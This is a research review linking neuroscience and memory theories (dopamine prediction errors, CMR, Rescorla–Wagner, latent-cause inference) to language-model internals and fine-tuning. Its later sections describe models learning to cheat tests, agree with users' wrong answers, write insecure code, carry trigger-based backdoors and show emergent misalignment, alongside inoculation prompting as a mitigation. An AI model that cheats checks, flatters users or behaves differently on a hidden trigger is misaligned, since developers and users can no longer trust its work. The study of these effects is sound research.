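The researchers had models write four candidate continuations at each paragraph break and kept the one that this probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for the next best method. A probe trained on MATH500 also helped with GSM8K. The gain does not show that the language model itself uses the signal, because the researchers' program used it to choose the continuations.

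To link the two kinds of neuron, Xu and colleagues zeroed the 20% of numbers in earlier layers that were most important to the value probe, and found that the peaks and dips of the "dopamine" neuron moved. Zeroing a random 20% had little effect on them. However, zeroing only 1% in one layer had nearly destroyed the smaller model's ability to solve problems, so the changes after zeroing 20% could reflect general damage rather than a prediction error that has lost its value signal.

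Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for carrying out an independent, pre-registered replication but do not give its results. They also say the names describe similar computational roles and do not establish a biological correspondence.

### Reading an error is not the same as learning from it

A probe can find a prediction error that the model never calculates. Suppose a model's activity contains an estimate of 0.7 for the chance of success, and attention has also copied in the estimate of 0.4 from the previous paragraph. A probe can output the error of 0.3 by doing the subtraction itself. Demircan and colleagues' method is less open to this problem because they did not train their autoencoders on TD errors, although they did select the features by comparing them with those errors.

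Even if a model calculates the difference, it might use that difference for something other than learning. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the signal could help the model decide whether to continue with a solution or go back. The model solves each problem separately and its weights stay fixed, so nothing carries over from one problem to the next.

Llama's two-step task involves learning across episodes, but the researchers switched off the TD-like feature at the word just before each choice. This could have disrupted the choice itself, the effect of earlier outcomes on later choices, or both. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated a similar difficulty by disabling parts of a simulated microprocessor. Llama could also recalculate values from its prompt before each choice, without updating anything.

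| Evidence | Reading the signal | Effect of changing activity | Effect on later learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine experiments | Cells respond to unexpected rewards, to cues that predict reward, and to missing rewards | Activating the cells changes behaviour | Rats learn about a cue that would otherwise be blocked |
| Demircan and colleagues | Correlations of 0.58 (two-step task), at least 0.75 (grid) and 0.60 (words) | Choices and predictions get worse | Not separated from the effect on the current choice |
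| Xu and colleagues | Average rank correlation of 0.28 with large changes in the chance of success | Accuracy collapses without the value neurons | Not tested, because each problem stands alone |

An experimenter could test whether the TD-like feature drives learning by altering it at a single outcome and then leaving it alone. If it does, raising its activity after an ordinary payout should make Llama favour the action that earned the payout in later episodes, as if the payout had been larger. Switching the feature off at that outcome should make the outcome affect later choices less. This would be the closest equivalent of Steinberg and colleagues' experiment.

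### Dopamine tests to repeat in language models

The timing of the signal also needs testing, because Demircan and colleagues recorded activity only before choices and could not follow the signal from word to word. In a TD learner, the error should appear where the text gives the number of points in early episodes, then move to earlier words as those words come to predict the points. If an expected reward does not come, the signal should drop where the text reports zero points.

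The two-step task could also separate TD learning from planning. In the usual version for people and animals, each first choice normally leads to one place but occasionally to another. If a choice leads to its less common place and a large reward, simple TD learning raises the value of that choice, so the learner tends to repeat it. A learner that plans with knowledge of the routes tends to switch, because the other choice usually leads to the place with the reward. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* reports that, in two monkeys performing a task of this kind, value signals in the caudate, a region deep in the brain, reversed after a rare transition, as planning would require. In Llama's version, each choice always led to the same fruit until the routes changed, so both kinds of learner would usually repeat a rewarded choice.

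A blocking experiment would show whether the Llama feature tracks the error or only the outcome. Under the Rescorla–Wagner model, the value of the added cue, B, should end near 0 in a prompt that blocks it and near 0.5 in a control prompt. If B then appears alone, followed by a reward of 1, the error should be about 1 in the blocked case and 0.5 in the control. A feature that tracks only the outcome would respond equally in both.

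## Comparing human memory models with attention and internal representations

Researchers have looked inside language models for patterns described by two theories of human memory. The contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model explains the order in which people recall a list of words. The non-monotonic plasticity hypothesis predicts which memories become more distinct from each other after learning. All the language model experiments described here concern in-context learning.

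### Why recalling one word brings back the next

In a free recall experiment, people see a list of words one at a time and then name as many as they can, in any order. After naming one word, they tend to name another that was close to it in the list, and they go forward more often than backward. Psychologists call the distance between the two words the lag, which is +1 for the word just after the recalled one and −1 for the word just before it.

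In the CMR model, which Sean Polyn, Kenneth Norman and Michael Kahana published in 2009, a person carries a slowly drifting context, a vector that represents what has recently been on their mind. Each word shifts it a little:

context(new) = ρ × context(old) + β × input

The input is what the current word brings to mind. The drift rate β, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each word changes the context, and ρ shrinks the old context to keep the vector's length at 1. The person stores each word together with the context just before it. Recalling a word brings back some of that context, which cues other words stored with similar contexts.

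Suppose the list is "lamp, river, apple, horse, chair", with β at 0.6 and ρ at 0.8. During study, each word's input is a marker for that word. The overlap (dot product) between two contexts is then 0.8 if they are one word apart and 0.64 if two words apart. When the person recalls "apple", suppose the input is 0.8 times the context stored with "apple" plus 0.2 times the marker for "apple". The table shows how strongly this input cues each of the other words.

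| Word | Lag | Cued by the old context | Cued by the marker for "apple" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | −2 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| river | −1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| horse | +1 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| chair | +2 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

The old context cues the neighbours on both sides equally. The marker for "apple" entered the context only after "apple" appeared, so it cues only later words, and "horse" scores highest of the neighbours. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) gives the same order of lags for people (+1, −1, +2, −2). "Apple" itself would score 0.80, but people rarely name the same word twice. The example also omits the context that remains from before the recall.

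If β is 1 and the input is only the marker, the context contains just the latest word. Each word then cues only its successor, so the model recalls the list in order.

### How induction heads copy a sequence

Language models can continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. If "apple" was followed by "horse" and then appears again, an attention component called an induction head attends to the word after the earlier "apple" and raises the probability of "horse".

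An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, and researchers have found two ways the pair can work. Suppose a text contains "apple horse" and "apple" later appears again. In the first way, the earlier head adds information about the preceding word to each word's vector. The induction head then attends to "horse", whose vector records that "apple" came before it. In the second way, the earlier head attends to the first "apple" and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the next position.

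*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An et al., 2024) shows that the context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model of human memory resembles the version of the induction head that fetches a position. In CMR, a recalled word retrieves its old context, which updates the current context, and the updated context retrieves the next word. CMR stores these associations in two matrices and updates them by the same additive rule as plain linear attention. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory* (2025) draws a similar comparison with networks that convert one sequence into another.

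CMR matches a standard transformer less closely than the Rescorla–Wagner model matches DeltaNet. Transformers use softmax attention and can process all positions in a text in parallel, whereas CMR has to update its context one word at a time. Ji-An and colleagues leave open whether CMR describes the mechanism in large transformers.

### Fitting the memory model to attention heads

To compare attention heads with CMR, Ji-An and colleagues gave language models 100 common words in random order, then repeated the list in the same order. For each head, they averaged the raw attention scores (before the exponential) from a word in the second copy to the words within five places of its first appearance, which gave an 11-point curve. They then fitted four constants in CMR to the curve: the drift rates during study and recall, the share of old context in the input, and an inverse temperature. They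 called the remaining mismatch the CMR distance.

Across 12 models, including GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, the heads with the strongest induction behaviour had average distances between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on how many heads the average covered. A bell curve with four adjustable constants did much worse, with distances of 0.97 to 1.0. The fitted drift rates were in a similar range to those from human studies. In the Pythia family of models, whose developers saved copies during training, the drift rates rose early in training, as the models got better at predicting the repeated words.

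The comparison with the bell curve is less impressive than it looks. The distance is the squared mismatch divided by the variance of the scores. If this is the variance across the 11 lags, a flat line at the average height would score about 1. A bell curve can form a narrow peak at +1, so it should fit an induction head far better than a flat line. Its score near 1 suggests that the fitting procedure did not find the curve's best settings.

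CMR is also a good fit for some heads that don't copy the next word, such as one in GPT-2 that attended most to the earlier occurrence of the same word, at lag 0. This is unsurprising, since "apple" had the highest score in the example above. A low CMR distance therefore shows that a head's attention is concentrated around the earlier occurrence, but not that the head uses a drifting context. Transformers could produce the same gradual decline if neighbouring positions had similar vectors, because a head that gave one position a high score would then give its neighbours fairly high scores too.

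Next, Ji-An and colleagues disabled the 10% of heads with the lowest CMR distances and tested the models on 2,000 passages of web text. They measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token than the 50th, which indicates how much it benefits from context. Most models benefited less after losing these heads than after losing the same number of randomly chosen heads, with clear effects in GPT-2 and Qwen-7B. But many of the disabled heads were probably induction heads, and what is known about induction heads would predict this harm without CMR. To test CMR's contribution, researchers could compare heads with equally strong induction behaviour but different CMR distances. Ji-An and colleagues note that other features of these heads might explain the effect, and that the remaining heads can compensate for lost ones.

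### What whole models recall

Ji-An and colleagues measured attention scores inside a model, whereas human recall is an output. Bajaj and colleagues tested outputs, using a procedure from *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025). They gave models 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability the models assigned to each word coming next. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders to cancel out the effects of the words' meanings.

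In most of the eight models, the probability peaked sharply at lag +1 and was close to its usual level at −1 and +2. It peaked at lag 0 in the base version of Mistral and was almost flat across lags in both versions of Llama. The table shows the probability at lag +1 in the four instruction-tuned models after the researchers disabled some of their attention heads.

| Model | 1 induction head disabled | 100 induction heads disabled | 100 random other heads disabled |
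|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.30% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.35% | 0.16% | 1.44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.42% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |

In another test, the prompt contained examples of lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy. Llama moved correctly to the next letter 98% of the time. Disabling 50 of its induction heads reduced this to 28%, while disabling 50 random heads reduced it only to 90%. Qwen's accuracy fell from 97% to zero with 50 induction heads disabled, but was 100% with 50 random heads disabled. But when 100 heads were disabled, Qwen did worse without the random heads than without the induction heads, so comparisons after this much damage are weak evidence of what particular heads do.

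Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the sharp peak is specific to transformers rather than a copy of human memory. CMR can produce this peak with β at 1, but the context then no longer drifts gradually, and CMR relies on gradual drift to explain why people recall neighbours on both sides. The peak also follows from the account of induction heads as simple copiers, without any memory theory. CMR further predicts that nearby words on both sides should become more likely, but this did not happen in these outputs.

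The exponential in softmax attention may explain why Ji-An and colleagues saw a gradual curve and Bajaj and colleagues did not. If one word's raw score is 5 points higher than another's, its attention weight is about 148 times as large. A head can therefore have a human-like curve in its raw scores and still attend almost entirely to one word.

### Remembering the order of events in a novel

A broader idea behind CMR is that people remember when something happened by bringing back the context of that time. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. In the study, 97 people who had recently finished the novel saw pairs of 50-word passages and judged which came first in the book. Two Llama 3.1 models answered the same questions with the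 whole novel in their prompts.

People and models were both near chance at ordering passages that were close together, and did better when the passages were further apart. This shared pattern is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any imprecise memory for position produces it. For example, if a reader's estimates of the passages' positions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20,000 words, the reader will correctly order passages 2,000 words apart 53% of the time, and passages 20,000 words apart 76% of the time.

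The models did about as well after Pink and colleagues shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroyed the plot. This is evidence against the theory that readers work out the order from the plot. Measurements inside the models are more informative. The researchers looked for attention heads that retrieved information about a passage's position when the passage reappeared in the question, and one head stood out in each model. Its activity varied along a single direction with how far into the text the passage had occurred. Pink and colleagues had identified this direction using a separate document of random nouns.

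Experiments that changed the head's output give better evidence than the matching curve. Removing that direction from the output while the model read the two passages in the question lowered accuracy by 10–15%, to near chance. In the smaller model, the researchers repeated this test on every head and found no other that was necessary for high accuracy. Making the signal 1.75 times as strong raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9%.

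The result supports the idea that Llama retrieves a time signal, but it does not support CMR's equation for how context drifts. At the drift rate in the word-list example, contexts 20 words apart overlap by about 1%, so context that drifts this fast could not help to order passages thousands of words apart. The signal in Llama could simply record position, but it remained when the researchers switched off the model's built-in position encoding, so it does not depend on that encoding. A model with random weights had little of the signal, so Llama probably acquired it in training.

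### When learning pushes similar memories apart

The other theory, the non-monotonic plasticity hypothesis, concerns how two memories change when a person learns that they go together. Hebbian learning strengthens the connections they share, which should make them more alike. Theories of the hippocampus often predict the opposite, because keeping memories distinct reduces interference (the complementary learning systems theory relies on this too). The non-monotonic plasticity hypothesis combines the two predictions, so that moderately similar memories should move apart, while very similar or very different ones should stay as they are or move closer. A graph of the change in similarity against the initial similarity would be U-shaped.

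The proposed reason is that recalling one memory partly activates a similar one, and the brain weakens connections to memories that are only partly active. In 2022, Jeffrey Wammes, Kenneth Norman and Nicholas Turk-Browne tested this hypothesis by scanning people's brains while showing them pairs of pictures with controlled similarity. Moderately similar pictures came to produce more distinct activity in the dentate gyrus but not in other parts of the hippocampus.

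In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) adapted this experiment for six language models: four from the Llama family, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They replaced the pictures with pairs of tokens, x and y, and repeated each pair in a prompt (x y x y x …) until the model could predict y from x. They measured the similarity of two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors in the model's last layer. They then subtracted the pair's similarity at its first appearance from its similarity after repetition, so a positive change means that the vectors moved closer together.

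For each model, they used 12 pairs in each of 17 bands of initial similarity, from 0.1 to 0.95. The models learned the pairs within three to eight repetitions. While accuracy was still rising, tokens with low or moderate similarity moved closer together. Once accuracy had levelled off, the predicted U-shape appeared:

- Pairs with an initial similarity below about 0.5 became more similar.
- Pairs between 0.55 and 0.75 became significantly less similar.
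- Pairs above 0.75 changed little on average.

Kolling and colleagues then examined competition from the rest of the vocabulary, which would be very hard to measure in a brain. For each pair, they replaced y with each of 1,000 other tokens and calculated how similar the resulting vectors were to y's. The median similarity is the pair's "vocabulary interference". When they added pairs to cover all combinations of similarity and interference, similarity fell more, or rose less, in pairs with greater interference. Very similar pairs clearly moved apart when interference was moderate or high and stayed about the same only when it was low, differences that the original average had hidden.

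### Whether the U-shape supports the hypothesis

The non-monotonic plasticity hypothesis differs from simpler accounts in predicting that very similar pairs should not move apart. The evidence is weakest for this prediction. When Kolling and colleagues used real English words in two of the models, the change in similarity fell steadily as initial similarity rose, and very similar pairs moved apart the most. They attribute this to greater vocabulary interference among real words. In the original experiment, the U-shape also appeared only in the final layers.

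The way a language model makes predictions offers a simpler explanation. The model uses the last layer's vector at each token to predict the next token. In the sequence x y x y, the vector at x must predict y, and the vector at y must predict x. Once the model has learned the pattern, the similarity of the two vectors should depend mostly on these predictions and less on their initial similarity. For example, if the similarity ended at 0.5 for every pair, a pair that started at 0.2 would rise by 0.3 and one that started at 0.9 would fall by 0.4. The graph of change against initial similarity would slope steadily downward, as it did for real words.

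The original U-shape may come from pairs in which x and y were the same token. Kolling and colleagues' search started from a repeated token and replaced the second copy until the similarity fell within the chosen band, so the highest bands contained many pairs such as "gmail, gmail". For Llama 3.2 3B, all 12 of the published examples above 0.75 are repeated tokens. Both vectors in such a pair must predict the same token, and predicting it does not require them to move apart. If 80% of the pairs in the band around 0.9 were repeated tokens whose similarity rose by 0.1, and the similarity of the rest fell by 0.4, the average change would be zero, which would look like the stability the hypothesis predicts. A larger experiment with 100 pairs per band also produced a U-shape, but its pairs came from the same kind of search. Repeating the analysis without identical pairs would test this explanation.

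In-context learning can also reorganise a model's vectors in ways that don't require competition between memories. *ICLR* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B random walks on a grid of words, and the model's vectors came to mirror the grid. If tokens that occur together simply became more alike, that would explain why dissimilar pairs moved closer in Kolling and colleagues' experiment, but not why others moved apart. The need to make different predictions at x and y could explain both changes.

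Even a reliable U-shape would not show that language models and the hippocampus share a mechanism, because the hypothesis attributes the curve to lasting changes in the connections between neurons, and the models' weights did not change. A closer test would measure how strongly a competing token is active during each prediction, then raise or lower that activity. The hypothesis predicts that moderate activity will push the two representations apart and that stronger activity will not.

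## Does conditioning theory explain what fine-tuning teaches?

Fine-tuning continues a language model's weight training on a smaller set of examples, and it often teaches more than the developer intended. For example, a model trained on code that cheats its tests learns to cheat as well as to code. In 2025 two research groups independently found a way to reduce this, which they called inoculation prompting. They added a line asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, and left it out when they tested the model. The model showed less of the behaviour than one trained without the line. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in training production models.

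The method resembles blocking, in which a cue that already predicts the outcome leaves little error from which another cue could gain strength.

### Teaching capital letters without Spanish

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions the same way. Next they trained a new model with "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) of every example. When tested without that instruction, the new model almost always answered in English but still often used capitals. When they used a training instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

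The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, where inoculating against Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals. This did not happen in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the Spanish half included the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

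Tan and colleagues also tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect in three data sets. Without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

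Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used smaller models and checked whether the models still learned the wanted skill. They also measured how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning and how well it protected against that behaviour when used in training. The table gives the correlation between these two measurements.

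| Model | Wanted skill | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct | Solving coding problems | Hard-coding the answer to the visible test | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating restaurant reviews | Giving high ratings to any review that mentions ambiance | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing persuasive replies | Insulting the other person | 0.69 |

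Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings and mostly preserved the skill. The coding task was also run on Qwen 2 7B. With two of the four inoculation prompts, this model solved more problems after training only on cheating solutions than before any fine-tuning, probably because the examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

Both groups tested only training on fixed examples. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

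### Predictions from the Rescorla–Wagner model

No published study seems to have fitted a conditioning model to these results, so this account is a hypothesis. It treats the training prompt as one cue, P, and everything that training shares with ordinary use as another, the default context D. The outcome is a trait of the model's response, such as being in Spanish, and each trait has its own prediction error. P is absent in ordinary use, so whether the trait appears depends only on how strongly D is associated with it.

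Suppose that D starts at zero, that every training example shows the trait (λ = 1), and that both cues learn at the same rate. They gain equally until the error is gone, so D ends at

½(1 − V)

where V is how strongly the prompt elicits the trait before fine-tuning. An irrelevant prompt has a V of zero, so D ends at 0.5, half of what it would gain with no prompt. This is overshadowing. If an inoculation prompt has a V of 0.9, D ends at 0.05, which is nearly complete blocking.

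Changing the wording from one example to the next should remove the overshadowing but keep most of the blocking. If there are N wordings and the model treats each as a separate cue, D is present N times as often as any one of them and gains N times as much. D then ends at

(1 − V) × N/(N + 1)

The table applies these formulas to a wanted and an unwanted trait. The inoculation prompt has a V of 0.9 for the unwanted trait and 0 for the wanted one.

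| Training prompt | Wanted trait in ordinary use | Unwanted trait in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One irrelevant prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One inoculation prompt | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Inoculation prompt in 1,000 wordings | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Wichers and colleagues reach an equation of the same form from different assumptions. In theirs, fine-tuning changes a trait in ordinary use by

k × (level that training rewards − level that the prompt already elicits)

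The constant k measures how much of the change under the training prompt carries over to ordinary use. In the conditioning account, k is D's share of the learning, which was ½ above. Wichers and colleagues estimated k for 32 combinations of traits and prompts in GPT-4.1 mini and found values close to 1. Their training and test prompts differed by a single word, as in "Write a brief response" and "Write a response", so nearly everything in the training prompt was also present in the test. D should therefore have accounted for nearly all the learning even with overshadowing, so the high values don't show that overshadowing was absent.

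In the same experiment, inoculating against brevity left playfulness almost intact, but inoculating against playfulness had the unwanted effect of stopping the model from learning empathy too. Asking for a playful response already made responses more empathetic, so the prompt left little error to drive learning of either trait.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the same subtraction in probabilities. Suppose a cheating answer has a probability of 1% under a neutral prompt and 80% under the inoculation prompt. To make the answer certain, training must raise its log probability by 4.6 nats in the first case but only 0.2 in the second, because the prompt has already raised it by the other 4.4.

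### Whether stronger prompts protect better

The correlations in Wichers and colleagues' experiments have the sign that blocking predicts. But the prompts include neutral and unrelated instructions, so part of each correlation reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts rather than differences in strength among relevant ones.

Protection was also specific to the behaviour the prompt described. When Wichers and colleagues told Gemma to praise the user during training, it later praised users less but still agreed with their wrong answers. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt about subtle errors in code prevented emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt with no mention of errors did not.

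Tan and colleagues came closest to a true blocking experiment, using two invented personas. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish with one of these prompts. "You are Bob" protected against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. Since the name had no connection with Spanish before the first stage, its effect must have come from that training. "You are Alice" protected less well against capitals. The conditioning account can explain this only if Alice's link with capitals was weaker after the first stage. Testing the model between the two stages could check this.

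Some results do not fit. In the coding task, none of the prompts that Wichers and colleagues tried on Qwen 2 made it cheat before fine-tuning, yet they protected it much better than unrelated instructions did. An example of a cheating solution also elicited no cheating from Mixtral but protected it well. In Gemma, by contrast, three prompts elicited a lot of agreement with wrong answers but gave little protection. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in experiments on emergent misalignment, the prompts often failed to elicit either the narrow bad behaviour or the broader misalignment before training.

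A count of cheating answers can miss weak elicitation. If a prompt raises the probability of cheating from one in a million to one in a thousand, a small sample will probably contain no cheating with or without the prompt, even though the prompt has halved the 13.8-nat increase in log probability that training would otherwise have to produce. Alternatively, a relevant prompt might gain strength faster during training than an irrelevant one because it has a larger α in the Rescorla–Wagner model. If α is nine times as large for the prompt as for the default context, D, then D receives only a tenth of the credit even when V is zero. But this explanation can fit almost any result unless researchers measure α in a separate experiment.

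### Irrelevant prompts and changes of wording

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, two of Tan's co-authors, Riché and Warncke (2026), tested whether the method works partly through what they call conditionalization. They argue that a model can attach whatever it learns to any fixed prompt present throughout training. The trait then appears mainly when that prompt, or something like it, is present, even if the prompt has nothing to do with the trait.

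They repeated and extended seven experiments from the two original papers. In an experiment that taught pairs of traits, such as answering in French and being playful, irrelevant prompts partly or completely suppressed some traits, including wanted ones, as overshadowing predicts. In four other experiments, irrelevant prompts had a moderate effect, mainly on the unwanted trait. Three of these concerned emergent misalignment, where the wanted trait was the narrow behaviour the examples taught directly.

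In the Spanish and capitals experiment, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more to new questions. Overshadowing can't explain this, because an extra cue should never increase what the default context gains. Fixed inoculation prompts reduced the wanted trait along with the unwanted one in most of the experiments, which matches the table of predictions. Most points in Riché and Warncke's results are each based on a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

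Rewording gave mixed results. When Riché and Warncke used thousands of wordings to teach French while inoculating against capitals, the model learned French and still did not use capitals, as the formulas predict. But in most of the other experiments, the unwanted trait came back as well. Rewording removed all of the benefit of inoculation on insecure code, and most of it on another data set of cheating answers.

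If every wording elicited the trait strongly, blocking should have persisted when the wording varied. Either the rewordings elicited the trait less strongly than the original did, or much of the original protection depended on the fixed wording. Riché and Warncke conclude that inoculation usually combines a specific effect on the unwanted trait with indiscriminate conditionalization, in proportions they could not determine.

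### Training sets in which only some examples are bad

The two original groups disagreed about mixed data in the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, their joint announcement. Wichers's group had used a dataset in which half the examples showed cheating and half were correct. Adding a prompt that asked for cheating to every example worked well. Tan's group had trained a model on code that was half insecure, with an unusual token, or trigger, marking the insecure half. Such training creates a backdoor, meaning the model behaves badly when the trigger appears. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" did little to prevent this, but a prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when an unusual token appears worked much better.

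The Rescorla–Wagner model offers a way to reconcile these results. Suppose a prompt fully elicits the bad behaviour (V = 1). In the set without a trigger, the behaviour appears only half the time, so the prompt predicts too much of it. Training lowers the prompt and D by 0.25 each, and D ends at −0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would reach without a prompt. In the set with a trigger, the examples without the trigger lower the prompt and D by 0.5 each, and the examples with it raise the trigger's strength to 1. In ordinary use, without the prompt, the trigger and D then produce a total response of 0.5. If the prompt correctly describes what the trigger does, there is no error on examples with or without the trigger, so the trigger gains no strength.

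The first calculation does not cover Qwen 2, which did not cheat when asked to before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues obtained a similar result with Mixtral, which did cheat in response to some prompts.

### When the behaviour returns

In the conditioning account, the prompt keeps its strength, so using it again should bring the trait back in full, and similar prompts should bring back part of it. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated traits were easy to elicit. The conference version of *Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaced "suppress them" in the subtitle with "reduce trait expression".

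In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give answers that matched Hitler's biography when a question asked for a particular format. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of tests with that format. When training included the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of tests without a system prompt. When the tests included the training prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the behaviour back in many runs, although the rates varied widely.

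In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts contained an invented token for a quarantined environment. On questions like those in training, the misalignment score was 0.21 by default and 0.51 when the test prompt mentioned quarantine. Negating the training prompt often still produced misaligned behaviour.

A conditioning model can explain the effect of negated prompts if it treats shared words as shared cues. But wording only partly predicts which prompts bring back the trained behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found that prompts were more likely to bring it back when they produced internal activity similar to that produced by the training prompt. The relevant cues may therefore be patterns of activity rather than words. Their result is a correlation, so it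 does not show that the similar activity causes the behaviour to return.

Dubiński and colleagues also varied how surprising the training answers were. They trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 under the inoculation prompt or by another model. When they tested it with that prompt on unrelated questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. They also trained two other models on data with five levels of surprise, and misalignment under cues from training rose as the data became less probable for the model. An error-driven account predicts this, since more surprising answers should cause more learning. But one of the two models, Qwen3-32B, did not clearly benefit from training on its own answers.

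### Assigning experiences to separate causes

Latent-cause theory gives a different reason why fine-tuning might leave ordinary behaviour unchanged. The theory assumes that a learner explains its experiences by hidden causes, such as "dangerous situation" and "safe situation", and updates only its beliefs about the cause it thinks is active. Researchers have mainly used the theory to explain why extinction does not erase a memory.

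Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, set out a version with the Rescorla–Wagner rule inside each cause. On every trial, the learner weighs each cause by

prior probability × probability that this cause would produce the observations

The prior favours causes that have been active often and recently, but always leaves some chance of a new one. With Song and colleagues' settings, pairing a tone with a shock three times raises the old cause's shock strength from 0.05 to 0.79. A tone without a shock then has a probability of 0.21 under the old cause and 0.95 under a new one, so the missing shock favours a new cause by a factor of about 4.6. If the learner adopts the new cause, it learns from later trials that the new situation is safe, and the old association survives.

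This suggests that extinction should work better if the shocks become rarer gradually. Gershman and colleagues tested this in rats. After three pairings of tone and shock, the rats heard 24 more tones. One group received no more shocks, and another received them on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. A third group also received five shocks, but at shrinking intervals. Fear returned least in the second group. The original latent-cause model could not explain the difference between the second and third groups, so Song and colleagues added assumptions and searched a grid of settings for those that best matched the results. Because they fitted their model to the results, its success is weaker evidence than the success of the original prediction.

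According to the theory, inoculation works because an unusual training prompt makes the examples look like a separate situation, so the model's expectations about ordinary conversations do not change. This could explain how a prompt protects a model even when it does not elicit the behaviour before training. It also explains why similar prompts bring the behaviour back, since they signal a return to the training situation.

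The selective results are harder to explain. The same examples contained both the capitals and the Spanish, so a learner that assigned each whole example to one cause should have kept both out of ordinary use. But Tan and colleagues' models learned the capitals but not the Spanish. Latent-cause theory could allow separate causes for separate traits, but it would then need a rule for dividing the traits, and prediction error would be an obvious candidate.

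Latent-cause theory and the Rescorla–Wagner model can both explain why some misalignment survives later training on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a code format. In latent-cause theory, the conversations count as a new situation, so training on them doesn't change what the model learned in the old one. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the code format keeps its association with misaligned answers because it doesn't appear in the conversations. Only latent-cause theory predicts that the speed of the change in training data should matter, so researchers could test the two theories by comparing an abrupt switch with a gradual one.

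### Negation neglect and backdoors

The conditional-behaviour explanation, in which the model learns to behave a certain way when a prompt like the training prompt is present, does not require cues to compete. Ordinary use lacks such a prompt, so the behaviour does not appear. In the discussion of the joint announcement, a commenter similarly suggested that an accurate prompt limits where the training applies. One of the researchers replied that arbitrary prompts protect less well than inoculation prompts, so limiting the training to a prompt can't be the whole explanation.

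Some alignment researchers have linked this to negation neglect, in which a language model fine-tuned on documents that label a claim as false comes to treat the claim as true. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found and named the effect in *Negation Neglect*. For example, models came to treat as true the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic 100-metre gold medal. Even documents that gave the correct fact, such as the real winner, reduced belief only to an average of 39.9% across six such claims, according to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*.

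The proposed link is that a disclaimer, an inoculation prompt and a backdoor trigger all mark the training examples as a special case. Each can fail in the same way, with the model later behaving as if that context had never been there. But the link doesn't explain why this failure is usually severe with disclaimers and only partial with inoculation.

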